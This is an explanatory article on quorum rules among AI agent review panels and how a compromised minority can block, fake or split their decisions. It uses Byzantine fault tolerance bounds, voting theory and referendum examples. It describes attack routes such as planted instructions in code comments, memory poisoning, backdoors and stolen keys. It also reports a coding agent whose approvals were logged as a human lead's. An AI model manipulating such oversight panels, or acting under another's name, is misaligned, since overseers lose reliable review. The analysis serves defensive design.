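# Quorum rules among AI agents and how a compromised minority can manipulate them

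## What a quorum rule is and how AI agents use one

A quorum rule lets a group act only after a set number of its members have voted. Parliaments and company boards use quorum rules, as do distributed databases, in which several computers hold copies of one record and a change takes effect once enough of them accept it. Developers now apply them to AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that take actions as well as answer questions. A single agent may misread its task or obey an instruction that an attacker planted, so developers use quorum rules to let other agents catch the error. This fails if the attacker can reach the other agents too. Someone who controls a few voters, or misleads a few more, may be able to stop the group from acting, make it act wrongly, or lead two parts of it to act on contradictory decisions.

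A company might have ten AI agents review each software change before deploying it. Each agent votes to approve or reject the change, and the company deploys it if at least seven approve. This is a (10, 7) quorum, where the first number is n, the number of voters, and the second is q, the number of votes needed. A proposal's honest support, s, is the number of voters who would back it if no one interfered.

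Seven approvals out of ten is an approval quorum, because only votes in favour count towards it. A participation quorum counts everyone who takes part, whichever way they vote. If the company instead required seven agents to take part and then followed the majority, four approvals and three rejections would be enough to release the software. Under the approval quorum, a saboteur who wants to block a release can reject it or stay silent, with the same effect. Staying silent can work better under the participation quorum, because a rejection counts towards the seven votes needed.

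The system that carries out the deployment checks a certificate, the set of signed votes that proves the group reached its quorum, rather than following the agents' reasoning. In the design described in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), each agent signs a record containing its vote, confidence score, reasons, identity and role. The record also contains cryptographic fingerprints of the proposed change and the evidence, and a counter that advances as the system's state changes. The fingerprints stop anyone from moving a signature from a harmless change to a dangerous one, and the counter stops anyone from reusing an old approval. These checks do not prove that the change was a good idea, and He and Yu explicitly offer no mathematical guarantee of that.

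A group like this should have two properties, which computer scientists call safety and liveness. Safety means that the group makes no wrong or contradictory decision, and liveness means that it eventually makes a decision. If the company required all ten agents to approve a release, bad releases would rarely get through, but one crashed or hostile agent could block every release. If it required only one approval, any single agent could release anything.

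### Where agents vote today

Automated approval of software changes often requires far fewer than ten votes. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), the machine-learning project PyTorch now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's maintainers. The tool is an open-source take on RADAR, which Meta uses to merge low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a language model's review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, which at the extreme is a quorum of one, with the code's author as the only voter.

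Larger groups vote in multi-agent debates, in which several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five agents through two, three or five rounds of debate on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, a single agent averaged 72% accuracy and the best debate format 74%. A majority vote without debate reached 77%, so most of the benefit came from the vote. In debates like these, the most common answer wins, even if it has less than half the votes. *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of debate formats for legal reasoning, also tests true thresholds, under which the agents reach a decision only if more than 50%, more than 66% or all of them agree.

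Panels of model judges grade the output of other models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drawn from seven model families. In the main test, each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the panel's majority vote with that of 100 human annotators. The panel matched the humans on 72.0% of items, only slightly more than its best single member, which matched them on 71.8%.

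Validators that approve infrastructure changes come closest to the ten-agent example. He and Yu describe an agent whose job is to keep a database's disks from filling up. It finds a folder of active backups, misreads "active", and proposes deleting the only copies that could be used to restore the database. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, so ordinary checks let it through. In He and Yu's prototype, a panel of two, four or seven validators judges the proposal before it runs, with more validators for riskier changes. The rule weights each approval by the validator's record and confidence, and some specialists, such as a security auditor, can veto. The panels approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% when the proposing agent checked its own work. He and Yu tested this on 500 scenarios generated from templates, so the results are little evidence of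 how the panels would perform in a live system with an attacker in it.

In June 2025, the blockchain platform GenLayer launched a public test network with a similar arrangement. Its validators each use a language model to settle questions that ordinary blockchain code cannot, such as how to interpret a text or a web page. GenLayer told DL News that it randomly draws five nodes for each dispute. One node proposes a resolution and the others vote on it. If they fail to agree, a 30-minute window for challenges opens.

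Robot swarms can reach agreement without a central count. In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) had 50 Kilobots, robots roughly the size of a coin, choose the better of two options on a floor of red and blue tiles. Each robot broadcast its current opinion, for longer if its option seemed good, and from time to time read the opinion of one random neighbour. A robot could store information about only one option and kept no tally of the others' opinions, so agreement had to spread from neighbour to neighbour. By contrast, in *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop swarm software, describe Ukrainian combat systems in which software works out which drone is best placed to continue a mission, but a human operator confirms the target and decides whether to strike, without a vote among the drones.

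### How an attacker gets a vote

A compromised voter is an agent whose vote an attacker controls. An honest voter is an agent that follows the voting procedure, though it may still be careless, mistaken or gullible.

Text is probably the easiest way for an attacker to manipulate a reviewing agent. The agent has to read the proposed change, the proposer's reasons and any supporting logs, and language models do not reliably separate material to judge from instructions to follow. He and Yu count exploiting this weakness among the main attacks on their validators. In the ten-agent example, an attacker might hide a line in a code comment that tells any reviewer to approve. Because all ten agents read the comment, that one line could win several votes. The planted text can also be outside the proposal. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*,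 describes documents that corrupt an agent's long-term memory during a routine web search and alter its behaviour weeks later. Chu also describes tool servers that hide instructions in their tool descriptions, and compromised agents that pass malicious intent on to other agents that trust them.

Anyone who steals an agent's signing key can vote in its name. Even when no credentials are stolen, records may not show who decided a vote, as happened at the fintech startup Bashi AI. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) describes an audit by Adam Manji, the startup's technical lead, of a period when merges needed a second person's approval. A coding agent had submitted all 86 approvals that Manji's account gave on his engineers' changes, and 71 of 263 merges had no other approval. GitHub logged each approval as Manji's own, and he had kept no record of which ones he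 had decided himself and which he had delegated.

An attacker can also replace the model behind a key without changing the key. The substitute can keep voting under the old name because a signature doesn't identify the model that did the reasoning. A subtler attack is a backdoor, a flaw trained into the model that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. Chu cites a benchmark that covers eight strategies for planting one. Models also change without an attacker. He and Yu warn that providers' updates to the models they serve can make earlier measurements of a validator's reliability out of date.

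When outsiders run the voting agents, an attacker may be one of the operators. GenLayer's node operators choose their own language models, and an operator who controls the model, the prompt and the key can cast any vote. The project's main deterrent is slashing, which takes money from nodes that misbehave, but it was not yet live at the time of the DL News interview.

All of these routes give the attacker a vote. An attacker can also change an honest agent's mind, which may produce the same tally. Choi and colleagues model a debating agent as a set of weights, one per answer, and the agent adds one to an answer's weight each time it sees that answer. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on "reject" and 1 on "approve", so that it approves with probability one in four. It then counts its own rejection and four approvals from its peers. The weights become 4 and 5, and the probability of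 approval rises to five in nine. The calculation is the same whether or not the four peers were honest. Zakir and colleagues study a physical equivalent, a swarm containing stubborn robots that broadcast one opinion and ignore every message they receive. Each stubborn robot casts its own vote and also influences the votes of robots that are working as designed.

The two attacks need different repairs. The company can cancel a stolen key. A persuaded agent has a valid key and the right model and has broken no rule, so someone has to correct its information or ask it again away from the bad influence. Planted text can carry out either attack. An instruction that makes an agent approve regardless of the evidence gives the attacker control of the vote, while a falsified log can mislead an agent that is voting honestly.

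### Blocked, false and split quorums

An attacker who controls some of the votes can cause three kinds of failure. The first is a blocked quorum, which is a failure of liveness. Suppose that eight of the ten agents would approve an urgent security fix, so s = 8. If the attacker takes over two of those eight and keeps them silent, the count stops at six and the fix does not go out. A quorum counts as blocked only if the proposal had enough honest support to pass, so the term does not cover a proposal that only five agents would ever have backed.

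A false quorum is a count that reaches the threshold only through compromised, duplicated or misled votes. Suppose four honest agents miss a hidden flaw in a release and approve it. Three compromised agents add their approvals, which brings the certificate to seven valid signatures. The gate then accepts the flawed release, which is a safety failure even though every check passed.

In a split quorum, two incompatible decisions each appear to have enough votes. If a decision needs seven approvals from ten agents, half of a company's servers might receive seven approvals for version A while the other half receives seven for version B. That makes fourteen approvals from ten agents, so at least four agents voted for both versions. Equivocation means telling different parts of a group different things about the same question, and it works only until the two halves compare what they received.

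### The Byzantine generals

The standard model of lying components comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, and researchers in distributed computing still call a compromised voter "Byzantine". The three worked at SRI International on computers that had to survive a faulty part sending conflicting information to different parts of the system. In their model, generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the algorithm, and traitors may do anything. Every message arrives intact, the receiver knows who sent it, and a missing message can be detected. Under these assumptions, the generals can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal, though unforgeable signatures remove that limit. Lamport and colleagues did not define a bad plan. They reasoned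 that a few traitors could swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad.

Language-model agents fit this picture poorly. A loyal general follows the algorithm, but a language model can answer the same question differently on a second run, and honest agents may fail to agree even with no traitor among them. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) asked groups of four, eight or sixteen agents to settle on one of their starting numbers, with a two-thirds vote to stop. Of 600 runs without an attacker, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. Both models tested were small, and the larger did much better (67.4% against 15.8%), so the task may well be easy for current frontier models.

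Shared errors look harder to overcome. Kohli's nine judges made the same mistakes so often that their votes were worth about two independent ones. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers the extreme case, where agents sign correctly, answer on time and never send conflicting messages, yet all approve the same harmful change. The classical model counts all of them as loyal. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a study of trust between AI agents and blockchains, concludes that with such voters the old one-third limit on traitors becomes probabilistic, and lists what should replace it as an open problem.

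## How many compromised voters it takes to change the outcome

An attacker who knows how the honest agents will vote can fake a decision by compromising q − s voters, which is three for the flawed release that four honest agents approved. All three must be agents that would not have backed the proposal, because taking over an agent that was going to approve anyway adds no votes. An attacker who has to pick three agents before knowing their opinions has only a one in six chance that all three will be among the six doubters.

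To defeat a proposal, an attacker must compromise s − q + 1 of its supporters. The urgent security fix has eight supporters, so the attacker needs two of them. Picking two agents at random would work more often here, since both would be supporters about 62% of the time.

To block any proposal the company might make, an attacker needs enough compromised agents to stop even one that every agent would otherwise support. Setting s equal to n in the formula gives n − q + 1, which is four agents out of ten. If those four stay silent, the other six can't reach the required seven votes. To pass any proposal, including a release that no honest agent would approve, the attacker needs q compromised agents, which is seven here.

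These counts are for an approval quorum and change under a participation quorum, where the majority of those voting decides. Suppose six agents are in favour and four against. If one hijacked supporter votes no, the count becomes five to five and the proposal loses its majority. If hijacked supporters stay silent instead, the attacker needs two of them, because silence removes a vote in favour without adding one against.

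Two certificates of q votes each must share at least 2q − n voters, so a split takes at least that many equivocators, which is four in the ten-agent example. Four are enough only if the attacker divides the six honest agents evenly. Three then see and approve version A, three see and approve version B, and the four equivocators bring each side to seven votes. If the honest agents divide four to two, the smaller side reaches only six votes and the attacker needs a fifth equivocator. If the threshold is half the group or less, the formula gives zero or a negative number, because two separate groups of honest agents could approve contradictory decisions without any equivocators.

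For ten agents, the counts are:

| Approvals needed (q) | To block any proposal | To split the group | To fake a release that four honest agents back | Compromised voters the group can have without risking a block or a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

For each extra approval the quorum requires, an attacker needs two more equivocators to cause a split but one fewer agent to block a decision. The best threshold depends on which failure would harm the company more.

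### Why n has to be at least 3f + 1

Let f be the number of compromised voters that a group of n voters must withstand. To be able to decide when all f are silent, the group needs a quorum size q of at most n − f. To rule out a split, it needs 2q − n > f. The first condition means that 2q ≤ 2n − 2f, and the second means that 2q ≥ n + f + 1. Both can hold only if n + f + 1 ≤ 2n − 2f, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1.

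With three of nine agents compromised, the group is one agent short of the bound. The threshold can't be higher than six, because only the six honest agents can be relied on to answer. If three honest agents approve version A and the other three approve version B, the compromised agents can tell each group that they approve its version, giving both versions six votes. Adding a tenth agent, also honest, lets the company raise the threshold to seven, which the honest agents can still reach alone. Seven honest agents can't split evenly, so if four approve A and three approve B, the compromised agents can bring A to seven votes but B only to six.

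Lamport, Shostak and Pease found that unforgeable signatures remove the two-thirds requirement, but their generals could tell when a message was missing. On the internet, a silent agent may just be slow. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) explain why this restores the requirement even with signatures. If f of n agents may be compromised, the group must act after n − f replies, since the other f may never come. But the missing replies may just be late ones from honest agents, in which case f of the replies received are from compromised agents. The n − 2f honest replies must still outnumber these, so n must exceed 3f.

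A group must grow by three agents to withstand one more compromised voter. Groups of ten, eleven and twelve can all withstand three, while a group of thirteen can withstand four. Castro and Liskov point out that replicas beyond 3f + 1 slow the system down without making it more resilient. They also assume that machines fail independently. For that to hold under attack, they say, each machine should run a different implementation of the software and a different operating system, with its own administrator and password. Ten copies of one language model with the same prompt fall well short of those conditions.

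*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) applies the same overlap argument to stored data, where one program writes a record to a quorum of servers and another later reads it from a different quorum. If the writer signs the record, the two quorums need to share only one honest server, and n > 3f is enough. Without signatures, the reader can't tell a true record from an invented one, so the honest servers in the overlap must outnumber the compromised ones, which requires n > 4f. If readers also don't know how many compromised servers to allow for and take the most common answer, honest servers with out-of-date records can end up agreeing with the compromised ones, and the requirement rises to n ≥ 5f. A company with ten agents could withstand three compromised agents if their approvals were signed, but only two, with a threshold of eight, if it kept the approvals as unsigned log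 entries.

Malkhi and Reiter also drop the assumption that any f servers are equally likely to fail together. They let the designer list the sets that might fail at once, such as all servers with the same hardware and software. Suppose the ten agents come from four model families, with four agents in one family and two in each of the others, and an attacker has an exploit that works on any one family. By compromising the family of four, the attacker can block or split a seven-vote quorum. The company could instead require approval from every agent in any three of the four families. Any two such approvals share two whole families, at least one of which is honest, so the attacker cannot cause a split. If one family goes silent, the other three can still decide. However, two compromised agents in different families can now block every decision. For signed data, Malkhi and Reiter show that a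 safe and live rule exists only if no three of the listed sets cover the whole group, so a company with just three model families has no such rule.

The arithmetic so far assumes that honest agents don't make mistakes. He and Yu allow for mistakes with two more numbers: e, the largest number of honest voters likely to endorse the same bad proposal, and u, the largest number likely to wrongly reject a good proposal, abstain or answer too late. A bad proposal can't pass if q > f + e, and a good one can pass if q ≤ n − f − u. With ten agents, seven required approvals and three compromised voters, u has to be zero, so a single honest agent that times out could block a good release. The group can still stop a bad release if three honest agents mistakenly approve it, but not if four do, as in the example at the start of this section. With two compromised voters, it can still pass a good release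 without one honest vote and stop a bad one despite four mistaken approvals. Both e and u are statistical estimates, so these guarantees depend on the quality of the testing behind them.

Honest mistakes do not make a split easier, because an honest agent signs only once. If one trusted gate counts every vote and accepts only one decision per release, the company may not need to worry about splits, although the attacker could attack the gate instead. Without splits to prevent, He and Yu's other two conditions require only that n > 2f + e + u. Ten agents that made no mistakes could then withstand four compromised voters, with a threshold of five or six.

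### Voters that only lie or only fall silent

The 3f + 1 bound assumes that every faulty voter can either lie or fall silent, whichever does more damage. Many faults are more limited. For example, an agent that has used up its allowance of model calls stops answering, but it doesn't sign contradictory votes. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022) therefore count three kinds of faulty voter in *Basilic*, a family of agreement protocols. Let t be the number that may do anything, d the number that only send conflicting messages, and b the number that may crash or send useless messages but never conflicting ones.

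Only voters counted in t and d can help cause a split, so safety requires t + d < 2q − n. Only those in t and b can permanently block a decision, so liveness requires t + b ≤ n − q. Combining the two as before gives n > 3t + d + 2b. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that no protocol can improve on this bound when message delays are unpredictable, and that their protocol achieves it.

For ten agents with a threshold of seven, this allows three liars and three silent agents at the same time. The remaining four can still reach a decision because Basilic expels the liars. Agents sign their messages and compare what they have received, and two conflicting messages signed by the same agent prove that it cheated. The others remove that agent and lower the threshold by one. Once they have removed all three liars, the threshold is four, which the four honest agents can reach.

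The gain is smaller against a real attacker. Someone who fully controls an agent can make it lie or go silent as needed, so the agent counts toward t, and t still can't exceed three. The refinement offers a fairer way to count accidents alongside attacks. With one hijacked agent, the ten could also cope with two that have crashed and two that send conflicting votes because of a software fault. The simpler rule would allow only three faulty agents in total, rather than these five.

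Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also consider groups that are allowed to disagree temporarily as long as they eventually settle on one decision. The requirement then falls to n > 2t + d + b, so ten agents can withstand four that are fully compromised. Temporary disagreement might be acceptable for a website whose servers can run different versions for a few minutes, but not for agents voting on whether to delete a database's backups, since a later agreement can't restore them.

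### When honest voters disagree at random

Before a vote, nobody knows s exactly, because the agents' answers vary from run to run and they may have looked at different evidence. In a simple model, each honest agent approves with some probability, independently of the others. If each of the ten agents has an even chance of approving a doubtful release, it gets at least seven approvals about 17% of the time. If three of them are replaced with agents that always approve, that chance rises to 50%, because the other seven need to supply only four approvals.

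In a large group, the number of compromised voters needed to shift the outcome grows with the square root of the group's size. Suppose n agents vote independently, each with an even chance of approving, and a simple majority decides. The number of approvals averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Replacing k of these agents with ones that always approve raises the average by only k/2, because the original agents would have approved half the time anyway. That is a rise of k/√n standard deviations. If k = √n, the rise is one standard deviation, and the proposal passes about 84% of the time.

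Changing the outcome in a larger group takes more compromised voters, but they make up a smaller share of the group. Suppose 100 agents vote independently, each with a 0.5 probability of approving a proposal, and 51 approvals are required. The proposal passes with probability 0.46, which is below 0.5 because a tie fails. Ten committed yes-votes raise this to 0.83, because the other 90 agents then need to supply only 41 approvals and on average supply 45. Among 10,000 agents, 100 committed yes-votes have almost the same effect, although they are only 1% of the group.

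This result goes back to work on collective coin flipping, in which players who don't trust one another try to jointly produce a random bit. In the simplest method, each player announces a random bit and the group takes the majority. According to Goldwasser, Kalai and Park, in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, Ben-Or and Linial proved that this method withstands on the order of √n cheating players out of n, even if the attacker chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running. Their 1985 paper, *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, also proposes voting schemes significantly more robust than majority voting. It measures robustness with Banzhaf values, which express a voter's power as the chance that its vote decides the outcome when the others vote at random.

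Later schemes withstand more cheats if the attacker has to choose them in advance. Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues (2025) report in *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* that the best known one-round scheme withstands about n/(log n)² cheats, while about n/log n can bias any scheme in which each player sends one bit once. With more rounds, a group can withstand a fixed fraction of the players cheating, though no scheme withstands half. If the attacker can choose the cheats as the protocol runs, majority is about as good as any scheme in which each player sends a single bit.

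I doubt these schemes would help a panel that approves software much. A coin flip has no right answer, so its designers can use any rule that is hard to bias, whereas an approval rule has to reflect the voters' opinions of the proposal. The formulas also describe very large groups. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, n/(log n)² overtakes √n only above 65,536 players. The schemes are more relevant to drawing a panel at random, as GenLayer does for each dispute, because an attacker who could bias the draw might gain several seats at once.

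A committed minority has much less effect when expected support is far from the threshold. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 70% chance of approving a proposal and the group needs 67 approvals. The proposal passes with probability 0.78. Replacing ten of the agents with ones that always vote no lowers expected approvals from 70 to 63 and the probability of passing to 0.21. If the threshold were 51, the proposal would still pass more than 99% of the time with those ten agents voting no, and the attacker would need about 28 to reduce the chance of passing to about 50%.

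That larger number grows in proportion to the group. At 70% support and a simple majority, an attacker needs roughly 29% of the agents to reach even odds, or about 2,860 out of 10,000. The vote at a threshold of 67 also becomes less close as the group grows, because random variation shrinks relative to the three-point gap between support and the threshold. Among 10,000 agents with the same percentages, √n votes (100) would make almost no difference, and the attacker would need about 430.

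Procaccia and Rosenschein prove a general version of this contrast in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*. In the elections they study, each of n voters gives points to a fixed list of candidates, and the highest total wins. A coalition can't overturn a lead larger than the points it controls. When voters choose independently, leads are typically on the order of √n, so a coalition much smaller than that can almost never overturn one. If a coalition is much larger than √n but still a vanishing share of the electorate, it can almost always choose the winner when two or more candidates tie for the highest expected score, but it almost always fails when one candidate is expected to lead.

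Xia and Conitzer, in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extend the analysis to a class that includes nearly every voting rule in common use. If n is the number of voters and the coalition grows more slowly than √n, as n^p with p below ½, the probability that it can manipulate the vote shrinks at least as fast as n^(p − ½). If the probability followed that limit exactly, it would halve each time the electorate grew sixteenfold for a coalition that grows as the fourth root of n.

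*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) proves that the chance of a coalition of c√n voters out of n changing the result rises smoothly with c, with no sudden tipping point. In the 100-agent majority vote, five committed yes-votes raise the probability of passage from 0.46 to 0.66, ten to 0.83, fifteen to 0.94 and twenty to 0.98. Walsh found the same gradual rise in simulations of two other voting rules, reported in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) and *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010). A company therefore can't assume that any particular number of compromised agents below √n is harmless. Mossel and colleagues assume that every candidate has a real chance of winning, so their result doesn't cover lopsided contests.

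These theorems assume that honest voters choose independently, or nearly so, which is the weak point in applying them to AI agents. If the votes of any two honest agents had a correlation of just 0.1, ten committed votes out of 100 would raise the attacker's chance of winning an even contest to only about 0.6, not 0.83. The attacker's votes matter less because the honest total already varies so widely. But the same correlation makes honest agents more likely to approve a bad release without any attacker. The figures also assume that a committed vote changes no one else's mind. Where agents copy their neighbours, the fraction needed to tip the group depends on the network.

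### Weighted votes and the cheapest attack

These probabilities all assume that the compromised agents are chosen before the vote. An attacker who can see the honest votes first and then change ten of them does better, because it can change only votes that oppose it. In the even contest with a threshold of 51, the chance of forcing the proposal through rises from 0.83 to 0.97. In the contest with 70% support and a threshold of 67, the chance that the proposal passes despite the attacker falls from 0.21 to about 0.08.

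In computational social choice, which studies voting with the tools of computer science, Mossel and colleagues define the margin of victory as the smallest number of voters who would have to change their votes to change the outcome. They define bribery as the problem of finding the smallest number who would have to change their votes to make a chosen candidate win. For a yes-or-no approval, both numbers are q − s if the proposal is failing and s − q + 1 if it is passing. They can differ when agents choose among several answers, as in a debate. Suppose six agents favour answer A, four favour B and none favours C, and the most common answer wins. Changing two votes from A to B changes the winner, but making C win outright takes four changes.

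The margin of victory is also useful to defenders. Mossel and colleagues mention its role in election audits, where officials want to know whether faulty machines could have changed the result. A release approved by exactly seven agents has a margin of one, so finding a single stolen key puts the decision in doubt. A release with nine approvals would still have enough support if two were forged.

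When votes have different weights, an attack depends on the total weight of the compromised agents rather than their number. Some panels give more weight to agents with better records, as He and Yu's prototype does. Suppose two of the ten agents carry a weight of three each and the other eight carry one each, for a total of 14, and a decision needs a weight of 10. Blocking any proposal takes a weight of 5, and splitting the group takes 6. The two heavy agents together can do either, whereas each attack took four agents when the votes were equal. They can also push through a bad release if four of the ordinary agents approve it by mistake.

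An agent's weight can be a poor guide to its power. If three reviewers have weights of 5, 5 and 1, and a proposal needs a total of 6, any two of them can pass it and none can do so alone. Compromising the reviewer with a weight of 1 therefore helps an attacker as much as compromising either of the others. If the company protects its agents in proportion to their weight, that reviewer is also the least protected, and so probably the best target.

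Agents also differ in how hard they are to compromise. Suppose four of the ten read untrusted web pages and take one unit of effort each to compromise, while the other six see only the code and take ten units each. With equal votes and a threshold of seven, an attacker can block every release with four units of effort by compromising the exposed agents. Lowering the threshold to six would force the attacker to compromise a fifth agent, raising the total to 14 units. With the threshold at seven, faking approval of a release that four honest agents already back takes three more votes. This requires 30 units if those four are the exposed agents, because only protected agents remain to be compromised, but three units if all four are protected, because the attacker can compromise three exposed agents instead.

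The difficulty of an attack also depends on what the attacker needs the agents to do. Castro and Liskov observe that delaying a working machine or its messages is generally easier than gaining control of it. When seven of ten agents must approve, a block and a split both take four agents. A block only requires those four to miss the deadline, which an attacker might arrange by flooding them with requests. For a split, the attacker has to get four agents to sign contradictory votes and keep the honest agents from comparing those votes until both decisions have taken effect.

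## Blocking a decision by suppressing support

An attacker can block a decision without taking over any agents. The urgent security fix, for example, fails if the approvals of any two of its eight supporters never enter the count. The attacker could hijack supporters and have them vote no or abstain. The attacker could also delay their answers past the deadline, cut them off from the system that counts the votes, or make their votes unusable. Under an approval quorum, each method removes one approval per affected supporter, but some leave more evidence than others. In He and Yu's design, an agent that rejects a change signs its reasons, which someone can check later, whereas an agent that never answers leaves no reasons and may just look overloaded.

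*OTora* (2026) describes a way to slow an agent without changing its answer. The attack gets the agent to fetch outside material containing problems that require a lot of reasoning. In tests, agents took more than ten times as long to finish their tasks but still got them right. An agent that normally reviews a release in two minutes would then need over twenty, and would miss a ten-minute voting deadline. Tests of the agent's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Agents that share a model service may also slow one another down. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) points out that very long outputs in one session can use up the computing power that other sessions need.

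The checks that protect votes can also make them unusable. In He and Yu's design, if someone edits a comment in the code after five agents have approved it, the code's fingerprint changes and the signed approvals no longer match. Unrelated activity that advances the state counter could have the same effect. The company can limit this by freezing the proposal and its evidence while voting is open, and by restricting who can trigger changes to the relevant state.

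### When staying away works better than voting no

Under a participation quorum, voting against a proposal can cause it to pass. Suppose 100 agents may vote, at least 50 must take part, and the majority of those voting decides. If 40 vote for a proposal and 9 against, only 49 have voted and the proposal fails. A tenth vote against would meet the quorum, and the proposal would pass by 40 to 10. Any group of 10 to 39 opponents would therefore be outvoted if they all took part, but could block the proposal by not voting.

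A boycott also reduces the number of agents an attacker has to influence. If 60 agents support a proposal and 25 vote against it, the attacker has to turn 18 supporters into opponents, or silence 35, to defeat it. If the 25 opponents stay away, silencing 11 supporters is enough, because the remaining 49 votes fall short of a participation quorum of 50. Under an approval quorum of 50, losing 11 supporters would also defeat the proposal, whether or not the opponents voted.

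A quorum rule has to specify what counts as taking part. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) distinguishes a quorum of members who are present from a quorum of members who do not abstain. If presence is enough, an agent that answers "abstain" counts toward the quorum, so a saboteur who wants to prevent a quorum must not answer at all.

Oregon's local tax votes produced many real cases of the paradox. From 1997, the state required 50% turnout for local property-tax measures. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) cites a count of 1,117 measures, 141 of which failed because of the quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed if just enough extra people had voted to meet the quorum, even if all of them had voted no.

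Opponents usually have to decide whether to vote before they know how many others will. *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2013) analyses this choice. An opponent's vote changes the result only if it brings turnout up to the quorum, which lets the proposal pass, or if it stops a proposal that was ahead by one vote. If every other opponent stays away, a proposal that meets the quorum is far more than one vote ahead, so the remaining opponent's vote can only help it pass. When all opponents boycott, therefore, none of them has a reason to vote.

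Boycotts let a minority defeat a proposal that most voters want, but they can also backfire. Suppose the quorum is 40, with 45 agents against a proposal and 42 in favour. If the opponents stay away, hoping turnout will fall short, the proposal passes by 42 votes to none. Maniquet and Morelli show that this risk disappears once the quorum reaches half the electorate, because opponents can't outnumber supporters who meet such a quorum alone. Under an approval quorum, a no vote can't help a proposal, so opponents can vote honestly without risk.

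Real voters respond to the incentive to abstain. *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) examined referendums held in European Union countries from 1970 to 2007 and found that participation quorums raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. It found no such effect for approval quorums.

Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, ran a paid voting experiment with 216 students in groups of nine. Each student was randomly assigned a side, for or against a change, and a cost of voting. When opponents of the change expected to be in a narrow majority, a participation quorum of four cut their turnout from 67% to 40%. When they expected to be in a narrow minority, it cut their turnout from 46% to 25%. An approval quorum of three barely changed either figure. The participation quorum also raised the chance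 of an outcome that most of the group opposed by 4 to 11 percentage points. This happened with both narrow and clear majorities, whether they were for or against the change.

Organised groups can exploit the rule too. Herrera and Mattozzi model two parties that spend money to bring their supporters to the polls. In one example, the two sides are equally strong, and the party that opposes the reform stops spending once the quorum is high enough:

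| Participation quorum | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|
| None, or below about 16% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 35% | 43% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

Without a quorum, turnout would be at least 40%, but imposing a 40% quorum lowers expected turnout to 35%. With a 25% quorum, the boycott backfires because only the reform's supporters are campaigning, and they usually reach the quorum alone. Herrera and Mattozzi conclude that a designer who wants a particular turnout should set the quorum at less than half that turnout.

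Italy held five referendums in June 2025, each valid only if more than half of eligible voters took part. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Low turnout scuttles Italy referendum on citizenship* (2025), Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni visited a polling station but did not vote, and leading right-wing parties urged people to stay at home instead of voting no. Turnout was 30.6%. Citing Interior Ministry figures, italynews.online's *No quorum reached in June 2025 referendum* reports that 88% to 89% of voters said yes on three of the labour questions. That is about 27% of the electorate, enough to meet a 25% approval quorum, although opponents would have had more reason to vote under that rule.

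It is hard to tell how much of the low turnout was a boycott. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship* also cites lack of interest, and a boycott works partly because nobody can tell boycotters from people who don't care. In March 2026, Italy voted on a judicial reform with no quorum, so opponents could win only by turning out. More than 27 million people voted, and the no side won with 53.75%, according to the Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice*. The two votes concerned different subjects, so the higher turnout can't be attributed entirely to the lack of a quorum.

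Maniquet and Morelli's case for approval quorums depends on voting taking no effort. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023) drop that assumption in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* and find that the two kinds of quorum often have the same effect. Under either rule, an opponent who expects a proposal to miss its threshold can abstain to save effort. They still find that an approval quorum of about half the voters, or no quorum at all, is often the best choice.

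The assumption that voting is free probably fits AI reviewers better than people. An honest agent votes because it is instructed to, and doesn't abstain to save computing costs. The abstention paradox matters to the company mainly because an attacker can exploit it by silencing agents that would have voted no. An approval quorum prevents this exploit.

### Agents that run out of time

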